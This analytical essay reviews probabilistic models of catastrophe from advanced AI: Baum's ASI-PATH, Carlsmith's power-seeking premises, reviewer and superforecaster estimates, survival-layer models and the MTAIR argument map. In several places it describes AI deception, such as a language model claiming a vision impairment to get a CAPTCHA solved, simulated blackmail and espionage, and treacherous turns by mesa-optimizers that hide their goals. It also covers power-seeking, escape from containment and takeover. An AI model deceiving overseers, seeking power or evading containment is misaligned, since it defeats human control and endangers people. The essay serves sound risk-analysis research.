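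Bostrom also argues that human values are hard to build into an AI, and that a simple goal such as counting grains of sand would be easier. Goertzel accepts that human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but notes that AIs are getting better at learning complex things.

Bostrom expects an AI to protect its current goals rather than correct them, since a future self with different goals would not pursue the current ones. Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on similar values, although he allows that people might find some versions of those values abhorrent.

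| Condition | Probability on Bostrom's view | Probability on Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 10% | 51% |
| Humans fail to make the goals safe | 90% | 40% | 30% | 55% |
| The AI fails to make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% | 90% | 90.5% |

Baum and colleagues set the other three conditions to 100% and multiplied:

P(catastrophe) = 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 ≈ 0.25

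Weighting Bostrom's and Goertzel's views equally gives a 26% probability of catastrophe. Bostrom's views alone give 51%, and Goertzel's alone give 10%. Baum and colleagues observe that even 10% could justify extensive regulation, so on these figures the two men would agree that the risk is serious.

Baum and colleagues also explain why nobody should rely on the 25%. They had no justification for treating three conditions as certain, and they thought the creation of a seed AI was far from guaranteed. If its probability were 20%, the result would fall to 5%. Both experts might also be wrong, and some inputs could be off by orders of magnitude. Baum and colleagues conclude that the details of the analysis are more informative than the final numbers.

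The fivefold gap between the experts comes from three disputes. On Bostrom's view, humans are 2.25 times as likely to fail to make the AI's goals safe as on Goertzel's. The AI is 1.9 times as likely to fail to correct its own goals, and containment is only 1.2 times as likely to fail. The dispute over the treacherous turn, though the most dramatic of the three, therefore contributes least to the gap. This is because Baum and colleagues assumed only a ten-point difference on containment, since spotting bad goals is just one part of it.

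The averaging method also affects the result, as it did for the divided panel of experts in the first section. With equal weights, averaging at each step gives 26%, while averaging the two final answers gives 31%. The second method is more appropriate if the three disputes stem from one deeper difference in outlook. Barrett and Baum (2017) warn in a companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management*, that merging experts' views can hide differences in their basic assumptions, and that it is sometimes better to keep the views separate.

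Goertzel's theory of converging values also affects two conditions. Baum and colleagues point out that convergence could pull an AI with safe goals towards unsafe ones. In ASI-PATH, that would be a failure to keep the goals stable, so the theory should raise the probability of the fourth condition and lower that of the fifth. They mention only the effect on the fifth when they explain their inputs.

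More facts about existing systems may not resolve disputes like these. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a later analysis of arguments about AI risk, classified the points on which the arguments diverge. In debates about existential risk, 25% of these points were forecasts, compared with 11% of premises in general, and 37% were causal claims, compared with 29%. Only 19% were factual claims, about half their share of premises in general.

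Baum and colleagues applied their model to confinement, such as cutting an AI off from the internet. Confinement makes escape less likely, but an isolated AI may have less chance to learn human values. Bostrom favours strict isolation, while Goertzel thinks contact with people would make an AI safer. Because the model multiplies the chance of containment failure by the chance of failing to make the AI's goals safe, the effect of confinement on overall risk depends on how much it changes each one. If confinement cut the chance of containment failure from 51% to 40%, it would reduce the overall risk only if the chance of failing to make the goals safe, initially 55%, stayed below about 70%.

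### Gradual improvement and sudden takeoff

Baum and colleagues gave the sordid stumble 90% of the weight partly because AIs in 2017 could recognize faces but could not sustain an elaborate deception. That reason has since weakened. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) describes a language model that got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment.

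Other evidence supports Goertzel. In simulations by the AI company Anthropic, leading models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage, and follow-up work in 2026 found concerning behaviour in other simulated deployments. As he predicted, these models showed bad behaviour before they could take over anything, but such tests can't measure how many deceptions went undetected. If the treacherous turn were given all the weight, the 2017 estimate would rise only from 25% to 30%, again because of the ten-point limit.

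Self-improvement remains a prominent worry. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes among the feared pathways an AI that helps build more powerful versions of itself before people can understand it. In 2024, Baum wrote that self-improvement would be a much bigger concern if existing language models did most of the leading research on new ones. At the time, companies drove progress with human researchers and huge investments in computing power. Baum's assessment of the models' abilities is now out of date, but the warning sign is still useful because companies have handed a growing share of this research to AI agents.

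Several of ASI-PATH's branches fit the way companies build language models. An agent that is better at programming and AI research than at most other things resembles the specialist seed AI. A company that improves its models with more chips, better chips and better algorithms follows the three soft-takeoff paths. Training a model on ratings of its answers is close to the reward-and-punishment approach. Proof of safety before launch fits badly because, as Dung and Mai note, it is difficult to prove mathematically that a neural network is safe. Brain emulation plays no part in this work.

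The tree's division between "before takeoff" and "during takeoff" is harder to apply when each model helps build the next and there is no single launch. Gradual improvement gives developers repeated chances to test and correct their models. It could also create a new shared cause of failure, since one undetected flaw could end up in both a new model and its safeguards if the same agents help build them.

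The hard-takeoff branches still require a sudden jump in capability, as does the claim that developers will have no chance to correct a seed AI after launch. Baum distinguishes a rapid takeover of the world by one system from a gradual takeover by many. In the gradual version, which does not require any AI to escape, people entrust more and more of the economy to AI systems because the systems work well, until the economy can run without people and people can no longer switch the systems off. Baum also does not treat superintelligence as a requirement, and lists self-improvement as one of six abilities that might contribute to a takeover, alongside strategic planning, manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

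The companion chapter by Barrett and Baum had already relaxed ASI-PATH's assumption that superintelligence arises only through self-improvement, using a simpler tree in which people can also build one directly. A ban on self-improving AI would block every path in ASI-PATH, but not this direct route or the gradual loss of control that Baum describes.

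## Carlsmith's six premises and other chains of conditional probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, set out an argument for AI catastrophe as six premises and gave each a probability. The argument does not require a sudden takeoff or a single dominant superintelligence.

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls *APS systems*, which are AIs that have advanced capabilities, make plans and are strategically aware. "Advanced" means better than the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. A strategically aware system has a reasonably accurate picture of what it could do with power over people. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system whose objectives are slightly wrong might seek power even though nobody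 intended it to. Philosophers call this idea *instrumental convergence*. A system is *misaligned* in Carlsmith's sense if it would seek power in unintended ways in the situations it actually encounters.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
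| 3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A network with six yes-or-no nodes, each depending on all the earlier ones, would need 63 probabilities. Carlsmith needs six because he follows only the branch on which every premise is true. His estimate leaves out catastrophes on the other branches. For example, a company might accidentally release a dangerous system even if it looked unattractive to deploy. He therefore treats 5% as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

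Carlsmith was least sure about the third premise. Current training methods select systems for their behavior and leave their objectives hard to control or inspect. But testing should expose many problems before deployment, and a system that hides its objectives must care about being deployed and avoid detection. For the fourth premise, he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings but doubted that every developer would heed them. He put the fifth premise at only 40% because a trillion dollars in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than the end of human control.

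When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he filled in the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he later adjusted to about 4%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. His note gives no new values for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones changed. Since then, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* has turned the premises into interactive software, and Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* has replaced the point estimates with distributions.

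### Reviewers and superforecasters

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to criticize the draft and give their own probabilities for its premises. Twelve agreed to have their answers published. Their overall probabilities range from about 1 in 5 million to more than 77%, with a median just under 3% and a mean of about 17%. The reviewers were not a random sample, so neither the median nor the mean is strong evidence of expert opinion. Their probabilities for the individual premises are more useful.

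Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to ask superforecasters, generalists with strong records of accuracy, about the premises. They first answered alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform and updated their answers in May 2023. The table compares their median answers with those of four reviewers: the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

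| Premise | Kokotajlo | Wallace | Engineer | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 77% | 10% | 90% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 90% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 75% | 30% | 80% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 90% | 95% | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 95% | 75% | 90% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 98% | No answer | 70% | 98% | 40% |
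| Overall estimate | 65% | 2% | 2% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Reviewers differed most on the third and fifth premises. The product of Kokotajlo's answers is about two million times higher than the product of Thorstad's, and those two premises account for a factor of more than 140,000 of that difference. The two reviewers nearly agree on when APS systems will be feasible and on whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

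Wallace and the engineer both arrived at 2%, but for almost opposite reasons, which the totals alone don't show. Wallace doubted that anyone would build APS systems by 2070. The engineer thought they very probably could be built by then, but expected early accidents to prompt corrections before the damage reached $1 trillion. If APS systems turned out to be feasible and neither man changed his answers to the later premises, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the engineer's would barely move.

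In his review, Thorstad asked for a better positive case for instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the argument from power-seeking needs a strong version of that thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes one. If he is right, the third premise loses much of its support. But showing that these defences fail doesn't justify giving the premise only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, which would require some reason to think that power-seeking is rare or easy to train away.

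The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith on every premise, but their total is lower only because of the last three. They put the first three premises together at 42%, twice his figure, and the last three together at 0.5%, compared with his 25%. The biggest gap is on disempowerment. So they were more worried than Carlsmith that alignment would be hard, but far more confident that people would contain the failures.

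In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith reports that he moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' numbers. Their written arguments mostly hadn't persuaded him, and superforecasters have less of a track record on questions that take decades to resolve. He was also reluctant to defer to them on the sixth premise because he considers it largely a question of ethics, which seems right. One reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave the premise 50% because he thought the values of uncorrected systems might be only subtly wrong, or even better than ours. Skill at forecasting elections does not settle whether those values would be better or worse than ours.

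The superforecasters' own answers are also hard to reconcile. They gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 but only a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by then. The two terms are defined differently, so both figures could be right, though Carlsmith wondered whether the difference is large enough to explain the gap.

### The objection to long chains

Several reviewers suspected that the format itself produced low numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already made this complaint in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as an example. In August 2015, Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination, gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, and concluded that he had a 2% chance of winning it. By the time Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two,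 while prediction markets put it at 74%.

Yudkowsky blames three errors. People fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages happened, so their probabilities for later stages aren't properly conditional. They overlook other routes to the outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

The first error is a serious danger in Carlsmith's chain because the premises share a cause. Kokotajlo observed that much of the optimism about several premises depends on warning shots, meaning early accidents alarming enough to make people act. Another reviewer, the AI researcher Neel Nanda, wanted warning shots to be a separate variable. Someone estimating the fifth premise must assume that misaligned systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, which any warning shots failed to prevent. An estimator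 who still relies on warning shots as heavily as before will set the probability too low.

Small errors of this kind compound. Raising the probability of each of Carlsmith's first five premises by ten percentage points increases the overall probability from 5% to 12%.

The Trump example is weak evidence for a general bias, though. Yudkowsky picked it after Silver's forecast had started to fail, and events with a 2% probability sometimes happen. One commenter on the essay complained that the name makes it easy to confuse these mistakes with merely dividing a question into parts. Another quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters there broke questions down this way all the time.

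Carlsmith had listed much the same biases himself. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises:

- APS systems become feasible (65%).
- Alignment is much harder than building misaligned systems that look attractive (35%).
- The misaligned systems disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%).

The product is again about 5%. Carlsmith also rewrote both versions in terms of avoiding catastrophe, and got about 95%. But he didn't think this removed much of the bias, because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps. His better reply is that some outcomes require many things to happen. Answering comments on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he pointed out that not breaking a claim into steps can hide how many conditions it depends on.

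The format does not always produce a low estimate. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Splitting the question into stages may have lowered his answers, or he may have been counting catastrophes that the premises leave out.

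Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether multiplying their answers gave a different result from estimating the overall probability. Their median overall estimate was 1%, while their median answers to the six premises multiply to 0.2%. Medians can produce such a gap even when every forecaster is consistent, so the fallacy may not be the cause. For example, if three people give two premises probabilities of 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 20% and 20%, the median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. The three people's own products, however, are 9%, 9% and 4%, so their median is 9%.

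*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the opposite bias, in which listing many alternative routes to an event can inflate its estimated probability. Ten independent 5% chances combine to about 40%, as with the ten seed-AI projects in the previous section. An estimator who is uncomfortable with small numbers and puts each chance at 10% will get about 65%.

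Soares had a deeper objection, which the forecaster Eli Lifland shared. They thought survival required many things to go right, so the long chain of conditions belonged in the argument for survival. If humanity had to pass five tests, with an 80% chance of passing each, the chance of failing at least one would be 67%. Soares expects capabilities to jump, because a design for molecular machines that is 90% finished does not do 90% of the damage. He therefore expects only a narrow range of capabilities at which a system could cause a frightening accident that people could still correct. Carlsmith replied that early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and improved gradually. Their dispute bears directly on the fourth and fifth premises, and rearranging the chain would not resolve it.

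### Survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from survival, but in their model humanity needs only one thing to go right. They describe four layers of protection:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
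- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the AIs that would destroy it.

Doom requires all four to fail, and its probability is the product of the four failure probabilities, each conditional on the earlier failures:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | no plateau of either kind) × P(oversight fails | all the others fail)

Cappelen and colleagues apply this to several imaginary people. The first four columns of numbers are chances of success.

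| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also describe a pessimist who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of success, and report a risk of doom between 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴).

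They reject the strong optimist's numbers because every layer faces a serious problem. Recent progress and heavy investment count against a technical plateau. A lasting ban would need every rival to give up the benefits of better AI. People and AIs may compete for resources. Oversight would have to work for the whole period the model covers, which is thousands of years. Someone who thinks the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us needs at least 75% confidence in alignment or oversight to keep the risk of doom below 5%.

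This approach makes optimists say how they expect humanity to survive. It is still open to the multiple-stage objection, because the probability of doom is still a product of conditional probabilities. A person who answers "50%" for every layer out of caution gets a 6.25% probability of doom with four layers and would get about 3% with five.

Marco Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that even a person with no idea about any layer should not arrive at 6.25%. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Grossi divides successful oversight equally between methods that depend on aligned AI and methods that don't. Once alignment has failed, the first half is unavailable, so the chance that oversight succeeds falls from 50% to 25%:

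0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

Grossi calls this a rise of roughly 33%, but going from 6.25% to 9.375% is a rise of 50%. He then adds a third kind of oversight, which works by banning powerful AI and is unavailable once a ban has failed. If the three kinds have equal shares, only a third of the original 50% remains, and the probability of doom rises to 10.4%.

The formula of Cappelen and colleagues already allows for this. Their 50% for oversight is the chance that it works *after* alignment has failed, so someone who means that has no reason to change the number. Grossi's point applies to people who give oversight a 50% chance in general and then use that number as the formula's last probability. His inputs are also inconsistent. He assumes that alignment guarantees the first kind of oversight, and that alone would give this kind a 50% chance, but his equal split gives it 25%. Assuming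 instead that the first kind is only 50% likely given alignment removes the inconsistency and preserves the 9.4%.

Efforts to strengthen one layer can weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and a stronger AI defeats the technology ten years later. Grossi describes the reverse case, in which a failed attempt at a ban cuts off research funding, AI improves anyway, and the methods for overseeing it become outdated.

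The list of layers may also be incomplete. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, describes a world in which many powerful, misaligned AIs survive by keeping each other in check, and humanity is safe as a side effect. Leaving out ways to survive makes the estimate of doom too high, just as leaving out routes to catastrophe makes Carlsmith's too low. Dung suggests using the layered kind of model as an upper bound and Carlsmith's kind as a lower bound. If the lower bound were higher than the upper bound, at least one of them would be wrong.

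Adding a layer for "other survival stories" does not help much, because nobody knows how likely it is. Grossi shows that giving it even odds halves the 6.25%, and that dividing it into four unknown stories with even odds each cuts the total to 0.39%. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to listing the reasons a friend might miss a party, where a short list (illness, a better party, a cancelled babysitter) usually includes the real one. However, people can make that list because they have seen many friends miss parties, and they have no such experience of civilizations surviving powerful AI.

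Dung's lower and upper bounds would also have to describe the same event. Carlsmith counts nearly any permanent, unintended disempowerment by 2070. Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead and exclude cases in which AIs hold political power but leave people free in their personal lives. Such a case could count towards Carlsmith's lower bound but not towards Cappelen and colleagues' upper bound.

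## The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project's map of the arguments

Carlsmith's chain can represent a disagreement about how hard alignment will be, but not the reasons for it, which may go back to older disputes about how intelligence evolved or how quickly technology improves. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) set out to add those reasons to the graph. The team wanted to map the debate's *cruxes*, questions whose answers would substantially change someone's view of the risk, and then assign them probabilities.

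### From a drawing to a software model

The project grew out of a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019). Its boxes contain disputed hypotheses, dangerous scenarios and approaches to research. One hypothesis is that the first AGI will act like a single agent pursuing goals. People who believe this have more reason to fear a superintelligence that resists correction and to want something close to a proof of safety, while those who instead expect a broad collection of specialized AI services have more reason to rely on fixing problems as they appear.

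Cottier and Shah describe their arrows as "flows of evidence or soft relations". They made the diagram in Google Drawings and left out some weaker connections to avoid clutter. When a reader later asked about the arrow from goal-directed AGI to people being outcompeted economically, one of them offered a plausible reason but was no longer certain what the original reason had been. In 2021 another reader began rebuilding the diagram in belief-network software and noticed that no arrow led from AI services to correcting problems through feedback, although better tools should make correction easier.

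This diagram might omit an arrow between two hypotheses for lack of space rather than because they are independent, so anyone converting it into a Bayesian network would have to check every missing arrow.

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded MTAIR for its first year, and members from outside the laboratory then continued it with a grant. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project, and Cottier joined the team. The team presented its map in a series of posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, that began in August 2021. Clarke and colleagues then summarized the map in a report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

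The team built the map in Analytica, a commercial program for decision models, where a node can be a *module* that contains a smaller graph. They planned to settle the structure first, using the literature and researchers' comments. Experts would then supply probabilities, and a simulation would use these to calculate the probabilities of the outcomes.

### What the modules contain

The map concerns *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning machines that can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do, or can quickly learn to. Nobody has seen HLMI arrive, so people argue from things they have seen. The first module collects arguments from human evolution, human culture, the human brain, the history of AI and current machine learning. The team boiled these down to four questions:

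- How difficult is it to improve intelligence around the level of HLMI?
- Does the difficulty rise steeply beyond that level?
- Is there an upper limit not far above it?
- Does progress depend mainly on how intelligent existing systems are, or on slower things such as physical experiments?

The team used a *naive Bayes classifier* to connect the analogies to the questions about difficulty. This method updates a belief on several pieces of evidence as if they were independent. It also separates whether a claim is true from how relevant it is to AI.

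If the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has the same architecture throughout, that would suggest that a simple algorithm produces intelligence. In an example with invented numbers, a uniform neocortex is 60% likely if intelligence is easy to improve and 30% likely if it is hard to improve, and the two start out equally likely. Proof that the neocortex is uniform would raise the probability of "easy" from 50% to 67%, and proof that it is not would lower it to 36%. Someone who has read the neuroscience and is 70% sure of uniformity should put "easy" at 0.70 × 67% + 0.30 × 36%, or about 58%.

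The assumption of independence is doubtful here. Evolution produced the human brain, so the small size of the human genome, a uniform neocortex and a rapid rise in our ancestors' intelligence might all reflect one fact about how brains work. Two independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if improvement is easy, would raise the probability that it is easy from 50% to 80%. If one piece repeats the other, the probability should rise only to 67%.

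Another module covers the paths to HLMI, such as deep learning or brain emulation, and when each might succeed. The timing depends partly on whether hardware or software is the last requirement to be met.

Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth describe what might happen next in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021). They distinguish a *discontinuity*, a sudden jump in ability around HLMI, from an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI speeds up its own development until progress is nearly vertical. Either could happen without the other. They summarize the positions of Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and a generic sceptic to show the range of views the map can represent.

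| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sudden jump around HLMI? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth afterwards | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
| Many comparable systems? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

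The table shows that Yudkowsky and Christiano, often treated as opposites on takeoff, both expect an explosion. They disagree about whether a jump comes first. A jump would probably leave one project far ahead of the others.

Cottier's *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* (2021) deals with AI systems that acquire goals of their own during training. Imagine training a program to find its way out of mazes in which every door is red, including the exit. The program might learn to search efficiently for red doors instead of exits, and nobody would notice until it met a maze with a different exit. A *mesa-optimizer* is a learned program that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, as this one does. In the map, an AND gate joins four conditions for this kind of failure:

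1. The HLMI contains a mesa-optimizer.
2. Its objective matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere.
3. The mismatch is dangerous.
4. People fail to stop the system's deployment.

The worst case is a mesa-optimizer that hides its objective during training, much as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Cottier compares it to an employee who works hard during a trial period and slacks off once hired. This deception makes the third and fourth conditions more likely.

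The map ends with outcomes that make an existential catastrophe very likely. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* (Cottier, Eth and Martin, 2021) divides them into two groups. In the first, a project with misaligned AI or malicious leaders gains a decisive strategic advantage. In the second, nobody gains such an advantage, and humanity loses control to many systems at once. This loss of control can happen in three ways. AIs might pursue poor substitutes for what people want until civilization goes irreversibly off course, they might collectively take power, or competition between people whose AIs follow instructions exactly might destroy most of what people value.

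Cottier, Eth and Martin acknowledge that this part of the map is too binary. It leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control, as well as worlds that contain both aligned and misaligned systems. Another module, on safety research, affects the estimated chances of avoiding all these outcomes.

### One route from human evolution to catastrophe

A reader can follow one line of argument through several modules:

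1. Human intelligence rose rapidly during evolution, without a huge increase in the pressure to evolve it.
2. Intelligence is therefore probably not very difficult to improve around the human level.
3. Few breakthroughs then remain before HLMI.
4. The last breakthrough therefore produces a sudden jump in ability.
5. The project that makes it has a long lead over its rivals.
6. That project can gain a decisive strategic advantage, unless governments or other institutions prevent it.
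7. If the project is also misaligned and uses its advantage, the result is a catastrophe.

Every step is open to dispute. For example, the comparison in the second step may be misleading, because language came late in human evolution, while developers have trained AI systems on language from a much earlier stage.

The effect of an answer also shrinks with each link in the argument. Suppose that each answer changed the probability of the next by 50 percentage points, which would be a strong connection. Along a simple chain with six links, settling the question about evolution would change the probability of catastrophe by 0.5⁶, or less than 2 percentage points. The real effect could be larger because the difficulty of improving intelligence also affects the outcome by other routes. Still, someone looking for the question that matters most would probably do better to start near the end of the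 map than near the beginning.

Few of the steps had numbers. Martin and Eth proposed that "few breakthroughs" might mean at most two new paradigms and nine smaller advances, but they had not settled on what counts as a breakthrough. If hardware is what limits HLMI, the graph uses a fixed probability for each type of HLMI that slightly less computing power would mean much less ability, and it doesn't model the reasons for that value. Martin and Eth thought past changes in economic growth, such as the Industrial Revolution, suggest that the next one could make the economy double in days to weeks, and they planned to turn this into a probability distribution. Their account of takeoff gives no probability for a sudden jump, and the account of failure modes gives none for a decisive advantage or a catastrophe.

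The sixth step has a rough upper limit, because a project that produced more than half of the world's output would already have taken over most of the economy without a fight. In an invented example, a project that started with 0.1% of world output and doubled its output every month, while everyone else's stayed constant, would pass 50% after ten months. It would therefore need a lead of about ten months over its rivals, or ten years if it doubled annually. A project might need much less than half. Cottier, Eth and Martin point out that Hitler took control of Germany mostly by manipulating its politics, without first owning most of its economy.

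### Evidence and causes in the same graph

The arrows in the early steps of this route represent evidence, while those in the later steps represent causes. Learning how fast humans evolved could change how likely someone thinks a sudden jump in AI is, but the speed of human evolution would not cause the jump. A sudden jump would help cause a project's lead over its rivals. Step 1 therefore belongs in an argument network and step 5 in a causal model.

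The difference matters when someone uses the graph to choose a policy. It makes sense to ask what would happen if governments shared a leading project's technology with its rivals. It is meaningless to ask how intervening on our ancestors' evolution would affect AI safety, because nobody can do that. A study of fossils might still be worth funding, because it could change what people believe.

The MTAIR team said that their arrows show how information about one node affects the probability of another, and that only some of them are causal. This is harmless for forecasting, because Bayes' theorem allows a modeller to draw an arrow in either direction and get the same joint probabilities. It becomes a problem when someone sets the value of a node instead of observing it.

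One arrow in the takeoff module runs from the date of HLMI to the number of breakthroughs still needed. Martin and Eth concede that this may feel "backwards", since the number of missing breakthroughs affects the date and not the reverse. The arrow is reasonable as an inference from evidence, because if HLMI will arrive soon, there can't be much left to discover.

Suppose a government delays HLMI by restricting computer chips. Using invented numbers, assume it is equally likely that few or many breakthroughs remain. The probability that HLMI arrives early is 80% if few remain and 20% if many do, and the probability of a sudden jump is 60% if few remain and 10% if many do.

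- Before anyone knows the date, the chance of a jump is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.
- If HLMI turns out to be late with no interference, "few" falls to 20%, and the chance of a jump is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%.
- If HLMI is late only because of the chip restrictions, the date tells us nothing about how many breakthroughs remain, and the chance of a jump is still 35%.

An analyst who entered "late" into the graph to represent the policy would get 20% and wrongly conclude that chip restrictions reduce the chance of a jump by 15 points. The restrictions might change that chance in other ways, but this calculation doesn't measure any such effect.

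Drawing arrows from causes to effects, as Heckerman advises, solves this problem. If the arrow runs from breakthroughs to the date, observing a late date still lowers the probability that few breakthroughs remain. When a policy fixes the date, the modeller deletes the arrows into that node, so the estimate of remaining breakthroughs does not change. Similarly, the difficulty of improving intelligence could be a common cause of the speed of human evolution and the speed of AI progress. Evidence about one would then inform beliefs about the other without an arrow between them.

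Mixing the two kinds of arrow can also create loops, one of which Cottier and Shah noticed in 2019. People who believe that current machine learning can scale up to AGI have reason to look for ways to make such an AGI safe, and each feasible approach they find is further evidence for that belief. A Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so a modeller would have to separate whether machine learning can scale up from people's changing beliefs about it, or give each year its own set of nodes.

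### The 2023 model and its weights

The project's next model, in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, does not try to cover the whole map. One part is an *inside view*, which breaks the outcome into causal steps. It consists of Carlsmith's six premises, for which users can enter their own probabilities on sliders or choose those of Carlsmith's reviewers. The other part is an *outside view*, which judges the prediction by comparing it with similar cases. The article discusses five such comparisons:

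- **A second species:** humans displaced other animals, so more intelligent machines might displace humans.
- **Arguments about existential risk:** earlier predictions of catastrophe were not always right, even when detailed arguments supported them.
- **The most important century:** it would be surprising, on some views, if we happened to live at the turning point of history.
- **Futurism:** people who predict the distant future get little feedback on their mistakes.
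- **Transformative technology:** forecasters have often overestimated the effects of new technologies, including AI.

Some of these considerations appear in the graph as empty nodes with dashed arrows, which guide the user's thinking but aren't used in the calculation. After reading them, the user enters outside-view credences between 0 (no risk) and 1 (certain catastrophe). The outside view as a whole has a fixed weight of 1, and the user chooses the weight of the inside view, so a weight of 3 makes the inside view count three times as much. If the inside view gave 5% and the outside view 30%, a weighted average would be about 11% with a weight of 3 and 17.5% with a weight of 1. Users can also give some reviewers more weight than others.

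The article calls its outside-view methods simplistic and says it is close to impossible to merge the two kinds of argument "in any deep way". Choosing the right weights would not solve the problem, because an average makes sense only if both numbers are probabilities of the same event. The record of futurism is a reason to trust Carlsmith's chain less, but it does not provide a probability of AI catastrophe, and his estimate could be too low as easily as too high.

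The weights would have a clear meaning if the weight on the inside view were the probability that it is sound. Someone might be 75% confident that Carlsmith's breakdown is sound, and put the risk at his 5% if it is and at 1% if it is not. The total risk would then be 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 1% = 4%. But this calculation requires the probability of catastrophe given that the inside view is wrong, whereas users of the 2023 model enter how strongly the outside arguments support catastrophe by themselves.

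Averaging also mishandles arguments that support each other. If two independent arguments would each raise a belief from 50% to 80%, together they should raise it to 94%, but averaging gives 80%. If the arguments overlap, the combined figure should be lower than 94%, and no fixed weight can determine how much lower. The second-species argument, for example, overlaps heavily with Carlsmith's, since both start from the idea that intelligence brings power.

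Some of the outside considerations would be better placed inside the chain. For example, the article describes *sleepwalk bias*, a tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster once someone has warned them. This is a reason to lower the probabilities of Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, which concern how people respond to dangerous systems. Because it has little bearing on whether those systems are feasible, applying it as a general discount hides which premises it affects.

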